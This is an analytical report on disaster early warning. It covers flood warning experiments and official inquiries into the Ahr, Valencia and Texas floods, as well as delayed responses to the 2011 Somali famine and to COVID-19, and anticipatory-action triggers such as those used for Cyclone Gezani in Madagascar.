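In *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning*, Kreibich, Hudson and Merz (2021) argue for one of the six components, the recommended response. They note that flood warnings have long protected lives while financial losses have continued to grow. Telling people only that the river is rising may be enough to get them out of the house, but to save its contents they need to know what to move and in what order.

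An experiment can isolate the effect of a warning's wording. Typically, researchers randomly give each volunteer one of several versions of an imaginary phone alert, then ask questions about it. A short version might give only the hazard, while a longer one adds the place, the time, what to do and who is sending it. Because the versions are assigned at random, any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the text. However, most of these experiments measure what people intend to do. Volunteers at a desk read the whole message and do not have to collect children or find a bus, as people in a real emergency might.

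People don't always do what they intend, so measuring intentions can make a better message look more valuable than it is. Suppose that a longer alert raises the share of people who intend to leave from 60% to 75%, but only 60% of those who intend to leave are able to. The share who leave then rises from 36% to 45%, a gain of nine percentage points rather than 15. A warning agency could test conduct directly by randomly assigning phones in the same area to receive one of two versions of a genuine alert, then asking the owners what they did. This would be acceptable only if nobody had good reason to think one version was worse.

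### Why disasters resist experiments

Where floods are less frequent than in Bihar, a trial may end before one occurs. If a district has a one-in-ten chance of severe flooding each year, the chance of a severe flood during a three-year trial is only 27%. Adding more villages on the same river helps less than it appears to, because they flood together and depend on the same forecast. A hundred villages may provide only one test of whether the forecast was right and came in time. Researchers can use drills instead, as in Sri Lanka, but people who know their houses are safe may respond differently than they would in a real emergency.

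Deaths are the outcome that matters most, but they are also too rare for a household survey to detect. If the 5,582 households in Bihar had five members each, the survey covered about 28,000 people. At the world average of 0.75 disaster deaths per 100,000 people a year, it would record about one death every five years. At ten times that rate, it would record about two a year across both groups.

Counting every death in the 319 communities, which have more than 3.6 million residents, would work better. At the world rate, about 14 people a year would die in each half. If volunteers halved the death rate, researchers would need about 47 deaths in the half without volunteers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take three and a half years, and longer in practice because flood deaths are not independent. One capsized boat can kill a dozen people, which can make an effective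 programme look ineffective.

Warnings also spread to control villages, because a loudspeaker can be heard in the next village and people telephone their relatives. A trial can therefore underestimate the benefit of a warning programme. Suppose volunteers raise the share of people warned from 30% to 70%, but news from their villages raises the share in neighbouring control villages to 45%. The measured gain would be 25 points instead of 40. Assigning whole panchayats instead of households reduces this problem but does not remove it. A trial can also overestimate the benefit if people who are warned early fill the only shelter or take all the boats, leaving their neighbours worse off than they would have been without the trial.

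The most serious obstacle is ethical, because no researcher could justify detecting a flood and withholding the warning from half the people in its path. Jagnani and Pande left phone alerts running in the control communities, and Christian and colleagues gave both groups the same aid. Because of these safeguards, such trials can measure only the effect of adding to an existing warning system. The claim that having a system saves lives must therefore rest on other evidence, such as comparisons between countries or between similar disasters before and after a system existed. A shortage of money can make a trial easier to justify. If an agency can afford volunteers for only half the villages this year, choosing the villages by lottery is at least as fair as the usual method.

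### Remedies with causal support

| Remedy | Best evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, trained volunteers who pass on phone alerts | Randomised trial by Jagnani and Pande | More and earlier alerts; early signs of more preparation and lower medical costs |
| Cash soon after a flood forecast | Randomised trial by Christian and colleagues | Better food security and well-being than the same aid months later |
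| One program to alert every device | Timed drills by Gow and colleagues | Using separate programs caused delay; the replacement was a proposal |
| Fuller messages, received directly | Survey by Eze and colleagues | A link with protective action |
| Several channels; household plans | World Risk Poll | A link with being able to act |
| Involving communities in design | Community studies | Residents' and researchers' accounts |

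The causal evidence is strongest for the effect of volunteers on who receives a warning. But the trial tested training, payment, loudspeakers and home visits as a package, so it cannot show which contributed most. A government that copied only the cheapest part could not count on the same result. None of these experiments varied risk knowledge or tested the first-mile approach by giving communities control over a system's design.

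A remedy may work even if no trial has tested it. Household plans, for instance, would be fairly easy to test, because an agency could give the comparison households the same help with planning a year or two later. Suppose that plans cause only a third of the 23-point gap in the World Risk Poll, raising the share who can act from 60% to 68%. A trial would need about 560 warned households in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, and perhaps three times as many because neighbours tend to act alike. The Bihar survey was well above that size, but a trial would produce a result only if a flood occurred.

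## Inquiries into disasters that were forecast and still killed

Courts, auditors and parliamentary committees can often compel testimony and obtain call logs, draft messages and phone records, so they can reconstruct a disaster almost minute by minute. They have done so for three recent floods in countries with good weather services: the Ahr valley in Germany in 2021, the Spanish province of Valencia in 2024, and central Texas in 2025. Forecasters warned of dangerous rain before each flood, but the three killed about 500 people in total. The records show which of the four elements failed as each storm approached, and in what order.

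### The Ahr valley, July 2021

On the night of 14 July 2021 the Ahr, a small river that joins the Rhine south of Bonn, flooded along more than 60 km and killed 135 people. According to DKKV, the German committee for disaster reduction, the state parliament's inquiry held 226 witness interviews, heard 23 experts and produced a 2,100-page report, to which the opposition parties added dissenting statements. Prosecutors in Koblenz investigated the head of Ahrweiler district and the leader of its emergency command for negligent homicide. The state's justice ministry set out their findings in *Ergebnis der Ermittlungen der Staatsanwaltschaft Koblenz im Zusammenhang mit der Flutkatastrophe* (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2024). *Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (Berkler, Bettmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the state environment agency's forecasts for the gauge at Altenahr, where the water is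 normally 0.75 m deep.

| Time, 14–15 July | Forecasts and river | District of Ahrweiler |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Forecast peak of 2.5 m; regional flood warning rises to red | |
| 14:34 | | First app alert: avoid cellars, underground garages and streams |
| 17:17 | Highest warning level for the Ahr | |
| 17:40 | | Emergency command takes charge |
| 19:35 | Forecast peak above 5 m | Second app alert: avoid ground-floor flats |
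| 20:43 | Forecast peak of 6.9 m | |
| About 21:00 | | Command recognises the danger to towns downstream |
| About 22:00 | | Command declares the highest alert level |
| 23:09 | | Command advises people within 50 m of the river to leave |
| About 02:00 | River peaks at about 10 m | |

Monitoring and forecasting failed first. The morning forecast of 2.5 m was well below the highest level measured at the gauge, 3.7 m, so the district prepared for an ordinary flood, with pumps for cellars and sandbags for exposed buildings. A gap in risk knowledge made the error harder to spot, because the gauge record begins in 1946 and leaves out destructive floods on the Ahr in 1804 and 1910.

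The evening forecasts were more accurate than they look. Berkler and colleagues estimate that debris caught under bridges, and the surges when bridges collapsed, added 2 to 3 m to the peak. Without the debris and surges, the river would have reached 7 or 8 m, close to the forecast published more than five hours earlier.

By then response capacity was failing too. The emergency command had no duty roster, so attendance was left to chance. The district had never set up an administrative staff to support it. Most emergency calls went to a control centre in Koblenz, each municipality used its own radio channels, and mobile reception in the command room was poor. The prosecutors concluded that the command never had an accurate picture of the whole valley. The district head was there only from about seven to eight in the evening, and staff lost time telephoning absent people about decisions. The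 advice to leave came more than an hour after the highest alert level was declared.

Dissemination was the last part of the system to fail. The prosecutors found that some warnings were late, that they were not clear enough, and that the command had not used the best mix of channels. Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues surveyed 1,315 residents of the two worst-hit states in autumn 2021 for *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021* (2023). In Rhineland-Palatinate, which includes the Ahr valley, 29% said they had received no warning.

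Respondents who received a warning mostly believed it. On a six-point scale, 48% rated its credibility at five or six, and only 9% at one or two. But only about 15% expected anything close to widespread flooding and danger to life, so the weak stage of the warning response was understanding. The combined figures for Rhineland-Palatinate show that about 10% of respondents had received a warning and expected a flood on that scale. Thieken and colleagues recruited people through Facebook, local newspapers and mayors. People over 80 made up 0.5% of the Rhineland-Palatinate sample but 7% of the population, and the elderly were heavily overrepresented among the dead.

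According to the prosecutors, firefighters had warned a considerable share of those who later died, but some had refused to leave and others had gone back for their belongings. Rescuers found many of the bodies in cellars and underground garages, which the first alert had told people to avoid. In Sinzig, near the river's mouth, twelve people died in a home for people with disabilities when the water arrived at about 2 a.m., at least two hours after the order to evacuate the area.

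Germany introduced cell broadcast, which sends an alert to every phone in an area, in February 2023. Before that, residents had to install a warning app, and only about 18% of people in the district had subscribed to the one the district used. The change lets warnings reach more people, but a broadcast at 14:34 with the same text would still have described a flood in the cellar. Experts quoted in Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's adaptation efforts still lagging five years after Ahr Valley flood desaster* warned that similar rain could cause another catastrophe and counted 33 regions in Germany with comparable geography.

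### Valencia, October 2024

On 29 October 2024, a storm of the type Spanish forecasters call a DANA caused floods that killed about 230 people, most of them in the province of Valencia. The forecast came early. AEMET, the national weather agency, issued its highest warning at about 07:30.

| Time, 29 October | Event | Hours after the red warning |
|---|---|---|
| About 07:30 | AEMET issues a red warning for rain | 0 |
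| About 17:00 | The regional emergency committee meets | 9.5 |
| 17:10 | People are already calling the emergency number about the flooding | 9.7 |
| 20:11 | The regional government sends an alert to mobile phones | 12.7 |

The regional government had the authority to send the alert. Its emergencies minister, Salomé Pradas, was responsible for the response, and its president, Carlos Mazón, spent several hours of that afternoon at lunch with a journalist. In March 2025 the investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, analysed recordings of the emergency calls. Ara's *The DANA judge asserts that the Mazón government "knew perfectly well"* (2025) reports her conclusion that the government knew the Poio ravine had overflowed and still took hours to alert the public. The ravine carries water from the hills to towns south of the city. Some of those towns had seen little rain, so a rain warning was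 a poor guide to the danger there.

Response capacity failed first, because the regional government received the red warning but took most of the day to assemble the people who could act on it. Dissemination failed next, as the alert went out three hours after the calls began and advised against travel in the province without advising people to go to an upper floor.

Nobody has yet settled who was legally to blame. Orain's *Negligence in DANA management?* (2025) quotes the view of the judge, Ruiz Tobarra, that there were "terrible signs of negligent conduct" in the emergencies department. Mazón resigned in November 2025, and in February 2026 the judge said he should stand trial for negligence (The Olive Press, 2026). A higher court refused in March, finding no evidence that he had broken the law, according to Spain in English's *Valencia court rejects trial for ex-regional leader over devastating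 2024 floods* (2026). The judge then called him as a witness instead, on 24 March according to Ara's *The judge in the DANA case summons Carlos Mazón* (2026). A separate inquiry in the lower house of the Spanish parliament was still hearing witnesses in June (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026).

The remaining dispute is about cause. The judge's main hypothesis is that many of the deaths were avoidable. On 1 September 2026, Ara (2026) reported that Mazón's lawyers had denied any causal link between the deaths and the late alert, and had said Pradas was responsible for managing the disaster. A year after the flood, Ara (2025) still listed as an open question whether Mazón's absence had delayed the committee and the alert. The Koblenz prosecutors faced the same question about the head of Ahrweiler district. They decided that he had been obliged to attend but would probably have followed his experts'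 advice and changed nothing. That reasoning would help Mazón only if the experts in Valencia were not already pressing for an earlier alert.

### Central Texas, July 2025

The Guadalupe River flooded before dawn on 4 July 2025. At least 135 people died across central Texas, 117 of them in Kerr County, where two more were still missing. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) records when the alerts were issued. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) reconstructs the night at a girls' summer camp where 28 people died: 25 campers, two counsellors and Dick Eastland, who ran the camp. The camp is about 8 km upstream of the river gauge at Hunt.

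| Time, 3–4 July | Weather service and river | County and camp |
|---|---|---|
| 13:18 | Flood watch for Kerr County | |
| 01:14 | Flash flood warning to phones, radio and television | |
| About 01:45 | | Eastland wakes his son to help secure the boats |
| About 02:30 | | Counsellors report water in two cabins; the Eastlands tell them to put down towels |
| About 03:00 | River at Hunt reaches flood stage, 3 m | Eastland starts moving campers by car |
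| 03:39 | Forecasters fail to reach the county's emergency coordinator | |
| 04:03 | Flash flood emergency for Hunt | |
| 05:10 | Last reading at Hunt, 11.4 m | |
| 05:34 | New warning for the river as far as Kerrville and beyond | |
| 06:19 | | Forecasters reach the coordinator |

Response capacity failed first here too, on the evening before the flood. Kerr County's emergency plan rated flash floods "highly likely" and called for closer monitoring during a flood watch and possibly evacuating low ground after a flash flood warning. But the county judge, who heads the county government, was away, and the coordinator was ill and asleep and had not asked anyone else to take over the monitoring. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that county officials had already told legislators in July 2025 that key people were not awake. Only local officials can order an evacuation in Texas, so the state's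 emergency agency could move equipment into place and hold planning calls but could not order one itself. Kerr County would still count under the UN's G-4 indicator as a local government with a plan to act on warnings.

The camp's written plan told campers to stay in their cabins during a flood and wait for instructions. If there was a water level at which they should leave, only Eastland knew it. At least 39 other adults, not counting the cabin counsellors, were in that part of the camp, and none had a role in an evacuation. The committees concluded that every camper could have walked the short distance to higher ground at any time between the 01:14 warning and about 03:00. Michael Massengale, one of the investigators, said the plan "may as well have been no plan at all", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

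Dissemination then failed. The camp banned phones in the cabins and gave the counsellors no walkie-talkies, and mobile coverage in the area was unreliable. The weather service's river flood warnings, at 03:19 and 03:33, did not go to phones, radio or television. Hunt got its first phone alert 106 minutes before the river flooded there, but Kerrville, 15 km downstream, got its first 26 minutes before. The phone messages were also less useful than the full alerts. At 04:03 the full alert told people to seek higher ground immediately, but the phone version told them not to travel unless they were "fleeing an area subject to flooding".

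The South Fork of the river also has no stream gauge upstream of Hunt, so forecasters who could not reach the county by telephone had to judge the flood from radar and rain gauges.

Kerr County had no flood sirens along the river, and Texas has since passed a law to put sirens in flood-prone areas. Sirens wake people whom phone alerts miss, but people still need to know where to go. Camp Mystic had loudspeakers that staff used every day for announcements and bedtime music, but nobody used them on the night of the flood to tell the campers to leave. The new rules for camps may matter more, because state officials now review a camp's evacuation plan, whereas previously an inspector trained in food safety ticked a box. Legislators say their 2025 laws dealt with every deficiency except the counsellors' inability to reach the owners during the flood.

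False alarms probably don't explain the camp's slow response. The state climatologist confirmed that only two flash flood warnings covered the camp in the summer months between October 2007 and July 2025. If anything, warnings were so rare that nobody had practised responding to one.

### Officials as the first recipients

The last mile normally refers to households, but in all three floods the first recipients who failed to act were officials or managers. The probability chain begins with P(issued), which combines a forecaster's conclusion and the public warning into one event, but in Valencia they were more than twelve hours apart. Before the public heard anything, someone in the regional government had to receive the forecast, understand it, believe it and feel authorised to send an alert, and officials can fail at each of these steps as easily as households can.

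More volunteers with loudspeakers would have done little in Valencia while the government was still deciding what to tell people. A rule agreed in advance, such as an automatic alert when the water in a ravine passes a set level, gives officials fewer chances to hesitate. It also produces more false alarms, because nobody stops the doubtful ones.

### Bangladesh and Kamchatka

Cyclones in Bangladesh have killed far fewer people since those at the end of the warning chain became able to act. The cyclone of November 1970 killed at least 300,000 people there. The government and the Red Crescent then set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which now has more than 70,000 volunteers who spread warnings by megaphone, siren and flag, run drills and help people to shelters. Cyclone Sidr killed about 3,400 people in 2007. Cyclone Amphan killed fewer than 30 in 2020, after the authorities had moved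 more than two million people.

Cyclone deaths in Bangladesh did not fall steadily. A cyclone in April 1991 killed about 140,000 people, although forecasters had tracked it and the volunteer programme was nearly 20 years old. The coast had only a few hundred shelters for millions of people. Epidemiologists who surveyed affected communities found that nearly 22% of those who did not reach a concrete or brick building had died, while everyone who reached one had survived. People near a solid building may have been richer or further from the sea, but it is hard to explain so wide a gap unless the buildings themselves protected people. The 1991 cyclone is strong evidence that warnings and volunteers are not enough if people have nowhere safe to go. Bangladesh later built thousands of shelters.

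The fifty-year comparison is weaker evidence about any single measure. Amphan had weakened and came ashore in India, while the 1970 storm hit crowded, low islands at night around high tide. Bangladesh also gained embankments, better roads, mobile phones and sturdier houses in that time. Still, deaths fell by about 99% between 1970 and 2007 while the population roughly doubled, and differences between storms are unlikely to explain most of that decline.

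Tsunami centres sent threat messages within 10 minutes of the magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula in July 2025, and Japanese authorities told about 1.9 million people to evacuate. The first waves took more than an hour to reach Japan. Japan's meteorological agency issues tsunami warnings itself, based on the expected wave height, without waiting for a politician's approval. Coastal towns practise evacuation routes, and many residents remember the 2011 tsunami, which killed more than 18,000 people.

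The waves in Japan were little more than a metre high, so the event tested how fast the system worked but gave little evidence of how many lives it can save. The 1.9 million are the people the authorities told to leave, and fewer will have gone. At least one person died in a car accident on the way to safety. If the tsunami had been as large as the one in 2011, an inquiry would have examined everyone who stayed at home, but their decisions attracted much less attention because the waves were small.

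Both cases also had advantages that the three floods lacked. Forecasters can follow a cyclone for days, and an ocean-wide tsunami takes an hour or more to reach distant coasts. At Hunt, the river rose more than 8 m in about two hours in the middle of the night.

### Inquiries as evidence

Inquiries are best at establishing the order of events, who had authority to act, and where people hesitated. Without the call logs, nobody could show that forecasters in Texas tried to call the county coordinator at 03:39 but did not get through until 06:19. Neither a household survey nor a country score would have revealed that Ahrweiler's command had no roster. Such details also correct early accounts. Much of the first criticism in Texas concerned staff cuts at the weather service, where six of the local office's 27 posts were vacant. The Inspector General found that the office had called in or kept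 on extra forecasters for the storm. But the finding that the vacancies did no harm rests on the word of the staff, who had an interest in saying so.

Investigators also choose what to pursue. Kerr County Lead, a local news outlet, reported that a national forecaster had sent a message at 19:10 on 3 July about "concerning trends" in the storms. It complained that the legislators did not follow up testimony about the weather. Witnesses have reason to be guarded when lawsuits or elections depend on an inquiry's outcome. *Here comes the flood, but not failure?*, a paper on the German floods, argues against a culture of blame.

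Inquiries are much less able to establish whether a different decision would have saved lives. The Koblenz prosecutors closed their case in April 2024 because German law required them to show, with a probability bordering on certainty, that particular people would have survived if the accused had acted properly. Their expert thought that a sound command system would have improved the chances, but could not say by how much. He also thought that a mass evacuation could no longer have succeeded by the time the scale of the flood was clear, and might have killed more people. The decision to close the case does not show that earlier warnings would have been useless. A government deciding whether to pay for a duty roster needs only a reasonable estimate of the lives it would save, which a criminal court has no reason to produce.

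A single disaster is also a poor measure of a service's usual performance. NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, objected that the Inspector General had judged single warnings against a 65-minute lead-time target that is an average. Over 43 flash floods between 2 and 6 July, the local office had averaged 99 minutes. The Inspector General replied that an average hides what happened to Kerrville. Both are right, because the average reflects the forecasters' skill but not the 26 minutes Kerrville had to respond.

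The largest gap in the evidence concerns cases in which the same weakness did no harm. Thieken and colleagues could check one weakness, the share of people who received no warning, because German researchers had asked similar questions after earlier floods. That share was three in ten in 2021 and generally similar in the fast-rising floods of 2002, 2005, 2010 and 2016. Yet the 2002 floods killed 21 people in Germany and those of 2016 killed 11, against 189 in 2021. The lack of warnings therefore cannot fully explain the 2021 death toll, and the size and speed of the flood, and its arrival at night, evidently mattered a great deal as well.

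Camp Mystic's history is similar. In 1932 the river at Hunt crested at 36.6 feet (11.2 m), less than a foot below the 2025 level. The flood came while the campers were eating lunch, and the director sent them out the back door and up a hill. In 1987 staff moved the girls from the two cabins nearest the river to the recreation hall, and the camp came through safely. Eastland began his response in 2025 in much the same way. Because the method had worked before, it probably looked like a plan, and the camp had passed its state inspections.

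These uneventful cases matter because they provide a comparison. Suppose that inquiries into five deadly floods find that four of the districts had no duty roster. If 80% of all districts exposed to such floods have no roster, four out of five is what we would expect by chance, and the finding is no evidence that rosters matter. If only 20% have no roster, districts without one are 16 times as likely as the others to suffer a deadly flood. Inquiries provide the four out of five but not the percentage for all exposed districts. In Germany, a survey could begin to estimate that percentage by asking the 33 regions that resemble the Ahr valley whether they have a roster.

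## Inquiries into warnings that governments and donors did not act on in time

Governments and aid donors often have weeks or months to act on a warning of famine or an epidemic, while officials in Valencia and Kerr County had hours. They protect people by releasing money or using legal powers. Researchers and an official panel have examined two cases in which such institutions waited, the Somali famine of 2011 and the first weeks of COVID-19.

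### Eleven months of famine warnings in Somalia

From August 2010, two monitoring services, the US-funded FEWS NET and a UN food security unit for Somalia, warned of a food crisis in the south of the country. According to Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, they issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to agencies and donors before the UN declared famine in two regions on 20 July 2011. In an alert of 15 March 2011, quoted by ENN, a network of nutrition specialists, FEWS NET predicted "localised famine conditions" in the south in the worst case and warned that even average rains would leave food supplies critical until May or June.

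Neither the agencies' appeal for Somalia nor the donations to it rose in response to the warnings. Donors had given $309 million by the day famine was declared and $625 million a month later, so they gave more in that month than in the previous seven. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) puts the deaths at 258,000. Tens of thousands of those people died before the declaration.

A famine declaration can't serve as an early warning, because its criteria include deaths from hunger. Citizen Digital's *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* gives the thresholds: at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and hunger kills two in every 10,000 people each day. In a district of 200,000 people, the death threshold is 40 a day.

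### Why donors waited

Bailey interviewed 30 people who worked for donors, aid agencies and warning services. Within agencies, it was often unclear who had to decide whether to act on a warning. Staff in the affected country emailed warnings to headquarters, where managers might receive 100 messages a day, and felt they had done their part. In one agency, these staff held back because they feared overspending their budget, unaware that an emergency response would not have counted against it.

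Donor officials took a greater personal risk by paying early than by paying late. If no famine came, the wasted money could be traced to them, whereas they shared the blame for a late response with every other donor. One agency worker said that asking for early money meant asking officials to "put their jobs on the line". Officials also wanted figures for deaths and malnutrition, which forecasters could not yet supply. One donor dismissed FEWS NET's February warning about the coming rains as "not useful to unlock resources".

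Bailey cites estimates by Cabot Venton and colleagues (2012) that early action on drought would cost far less than an emergency response: $85 million against $257 million in Wajir, a district of Kenya, and $209 million against $1,614 million in southern Ethiopia. Bailey concludes that donors could wrongly fund early action three times in Wajir, and eight times in southern Ethiopia, before spending as much as one emergency costs. This slightly overstates how many false alarms donors could fund, because they would also have to pay for early action in the year the drought did come. Including that year, the break-even point is about two false alarms for each real crisis in Wajir and nearly seven in southern Ethiopia. By the cost-loss rule, early action saves money when the chance of crisis is above 33% in Wajir and 13% in southern Ethiopia, even without counting the lives saved.

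Bailey thinks politics mattered more than these incentives. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled the worst-hit areas, and under US law aid workers faced up to 15 years in prison if supplies reached the group. Funding for southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011. *The Somalia Famine of 2011-2012* likewise concludes that counter-terrorism law outweighed humanitarian concerns until the famine declaration, after which the US government partly relaxed its rules. Bailey also raises the suspicion that donors deliberately withheld aid to weaken al-Shabaab, but calls it unproven.

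Seal and Bailey list five conditions for a timely response: agencies must be present, have access to the people in need, have enough money, have the staff and supplies to work, and be safe from prosecution. There were problems with all five. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, had left the area in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its food, and al-Shabaab then banned it from returning. Agencies kept their appeal low because they thought asking for more was politically unrealistic, so donors could say that nobody had asked for more.

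The evidence for these motives comes mainly from insiders explaining why their own side delayed, and Bailey worked on both studies. The timing of the money is better established, but it doesn't show that the declaration itself prompted donors to give, because television pictures from the refugee camps at Dadaab, in Kenya, appeared at about the same time. Bailey reports that coverage of another emergency led one minister's office to demand something to spend 10 million on "by the afternoon".

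### Later warnings in Somalia

Donors moved much faster in 2017. FEWS NET warned in January that Somalia could face famine, and money arrived within weeks. By the middle of the year agencies were reaching about three million people a month with food or cash, and no famine was declared there. Memories of 2011 probably helped, but Al-Shabaab also held less territory, agencies had learned to send cash by mobile phone, and a famine declared in South Sudan that February had already drawn attention to the region. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from a greater willingness to heed warnings.

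Avoiding a famine declaration is also a low standard. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that the 2017–2018 crisis in Somalia caused about 45,000 excess deaths. In 2022 a record drought brought the country to the brink of famine again, and WFP credits a rapid expansion of aid with helping to prevent it. The drought still killed an estimated 43,000 people that year.

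Two warnings in 2026 show how hard it is to prove that early action worked. In April, analysts judged the district of Burhakaba to be at risk of famine, with 37.1% of young children acutely malnourished. By August the rate was 22.6%. *A new risk of famine arises* (2026), by FSNAU, the UN unit that had also warned in 2010, attributes most of the improvement to extra health and nutrition aid and better food supplies. But the seasonal recovery across the country was also better than expected, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

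In September the unit warned that displaced people in Baidoa could face famine if El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that brings heavy rain to East Africa, caused worse floods than expected. Planned food aid for the last quarter of the year would reach less than 0.5% of Somalia's population. By late November the severe flooding had not come, and analysts no longer considered famine an immediate risk (Williams, 2026, *Baidoa famine risk eases*). Baidoa escaped the worst case because of the weather. An official looking only at the outcome could easily conclude that the analysts had exaggerated, although they had presented famine as a worst case from the start.

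### The COVID-19 alarm of January 2020

On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 a public health emergency of international concern. At the time, this was the highest alert under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how countries report and handle outbreaks. Countries outside China had confirmed about 100 cases. WHO told governments to prepare to find cases, isolate them and trace their contacts.

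WHO set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response at its member states' request. The panel's May 2021 report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, found that too many governments had decided to wait and see, and called February 2020 "a lost month". Some countries, including South Korea, used the time to expand testing and contact tracing. Many others took their main measures only in March, when hospitals were filling and WHO had begun to call the outbreak a pandemic. Unlike WHO's January alarm, that word had no legal force under the regulations.

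By 11 March, when WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic, confirmed cases outside China had risen to about 37,000. They had been doubling roughly every five days, which multiplied them by about 2.7 each week. More testing accounts for part of the rise, but such fast growth explains why a delay of a few weeks mattered much more than it would in a slow drought.

The Panel also criticised the timing of the warning, as it thought WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, when its expert committee first met. Given how governments used the four weeks after the declaration, eight more days of warning might have changed little.

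### Information and the duty to act

In both cases, the recipients of the warnings already knew enough to take cheap precautions, such as buying food stocks or test kits. Better information would still have helped. Donors wanted forecasts of deaths in Somalia, and in January 2020 nobody knew how often people without symptoms spread the new virus.

Asking who would have broken a rule by doing nothing helps separate a lack of information from a lack of duty. FEWS NET's job was to warn, and it did. Donor officials had to account for the money they spent, but not for failing to spend money in time. After WHO raised the alarm, the regulations required governments to report cases, but not to follow WHO's recommendations. Even with more accurate forecasts, those who received the warnings could have believed them and still waited without breaking a rule.

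Countries have since amended the regulations. The new version, in force since September 2025, adds a higher level of alarm called a pandemic emergency, but WHO's recommendations are still not binding.

### How anticipatory action works

Bailey and Seal both wanted financing that pays out when a warning reaches an agreed level, without a new political decision. Aid agencies call this anticipatory action. They plan and finance the help in advance, and a trigger releases it before the disaster peaks. The UN set up its first joint scheme of this kind in Somalia in 2019, with an initial $15 million, according to CERF (2025), the UN's emergency fund. The Malagasy Red Cross's plan for cyclones in Madagascar, approved in September 2025, shows the steps involved in such a scheme.

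1. The planners choose a threshold, and name the forecaster whose figures count. In Madagascar, the national weather agency has to forecast that a cyclone with winds above 118 km/h will make landfall within 48 to 72 hours. A lower threshold, a more than 50% chance of landfall within seven days, starts the preparations.
2. They write down who will do what in the time available. The Red Cross plan covers warnings, evacuation, supplies for shelters and cleaning work in the community. Staff store the supplies and train volunteers beforehand.
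3. A donor or fund commits the money before any storm forms.
4. When the forecast crosses the threshold, the fund releases the money and the work begins. The only question left is whether the forecast meets the condition.

Anticipation Hub's *Getting ahead of Tropical Cyclone Gezani in Madagascar* (2026) describes a further check between 24 and 48 hours before landfall, when staff look at the forecast again and can call off the operation if the storm has turned. They do not call it off once they have told residents that help is coming, because withdrawing that help could cause resentment.

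### Cyclone Gezani

The forecast for Cyclone Gezani crossed the threshold for activating the Red Cross's plan on 9 February 2026, and the cyclone struck the east coast the next night. The Red Cross activated only part of the plan because it had little time and was already dealing with an mpox outbreak, floods and the damage from another cyclone ten days earlier. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation* (2026) gives a budget of 38,480 Swiss francs (about $50,000) to assist 7,300 people, compared with 25,000 under the full plan. The number of people volunteers would help evacuate fell from 10,000 to 3,000.

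Global Issues reports that some 600 home visits reached 80,000 to 100,000 people, which would be at least 133 people per visit. According to the Anticipation Hub, local radio also carried the warnings, so radio must have reached nearly all of those people. Unlike radio, the volunteers who visited homes could check that residents understood the warning and help those who could not leave alone, and they did both.

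WFP had its own threshold, a forecast of winds above 166 km/h within 100 km of the coast. Forecasters initially expected Gezani to weaken before landfall, so the forecast also did not cross this threshold until 9 February. According to WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation* (2026), the agency had $1.237 million ready and could have helped up to 55,000 people. It reached 3,150 people before landfall, paying about $54 per household. The payments totalled roughly $34,000, less than 3% of the money available. They were still the first cash any agency had delivered ahead of a cyclone in Madagascar.

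Money and permission, both missing in Somalia, were in place, but time and staff were limited. A lower wind threshold might have released the cash days earlier, but it would also have meant more payments for storms that weaken or turn away.

Gezani killed at least 59 people and affected 423,986, according to TimesLIVE's *Cyclone Gezani leaves 59 dead in Madagascar, displaces more than 16,000* (2026). Nobody has compared the places that received early help with similar places that did not, so the number of lives the help saved is unknown. The Red Cross surveyed women who received hygiene kits at the evacuation sites. IFRC's *Integrating Protection, Gender and Inclusion into Anticipatory Action* (2026) reports that 85% of respondents were satisfied, but many did not know how to make a complaint. These findings do not show whether the help brought anyone to safety who would otherwise have stayed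 at home.

### The totals for 2025

Agencies activated such plans 146 times in 54 countries in 2025, releasing almost $120 million and reaching 9.6 million people, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). The number of active plans rose from 154 to 262 in a year.

The summary's total of 9.6 million people reached seems to leave out at least some of those who received only a warning, since the summary also mentions "many more people" covered by warnings. According to the notes to the data, Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action in 2025*, the underlying tables do include these people, although some organisations do not count them as recipients. Where an agency gives a range, the tables use the midpoint. Under these rules, Madagascar's radio audience would count as 90,000 people, and the households that received cash as 3,150.

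The notes also show that some active plans have no agreed amount of funding. Agencies decide the amount when the time comes, so these plans still depend on the kind of decision that failed in 2011.

### Objections to triggers

A trigger responds only to what its designers thought of measuring. The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, launched in 2017, offered poor countries insurance against epidemics. Its rules required at least 20 deaths in a second country, so the insurance paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic of 2018–2020 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed more than 2,000 people but barely crossed the border. For COVID-19 the rules required 12 weeks of outbreak data, and the facility did not announce a payment until April 2020, when it announced $196 million. Defenders of triggers can reply that these triggers were badly chosen, since they waited for deaths,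 as a famine declaration does. Agencies can also keep some money for officials to release at their discretion when an event fits no formula, which brings back human hesitation only in those unusual cases.

Triggers also produce false alarms. Start Network's *Anticipatory Action for Cyclones in Madagascar* (2024), an evaluation of an earlier scheme, found that agencies had abandoned work in some districts when a cyclone changed course. The usual solution is to start with measures that help whether or not the storm arrives, such as repairing a shelter. Bailey's cost figures support tolerating some false alarms for drought, but they are weaker evidence for doing so for cyclones, where the warning time is so short that much of the help may come late anyway. In the Start Network scheme, only 25% of recipients received help in the three days before landfall.

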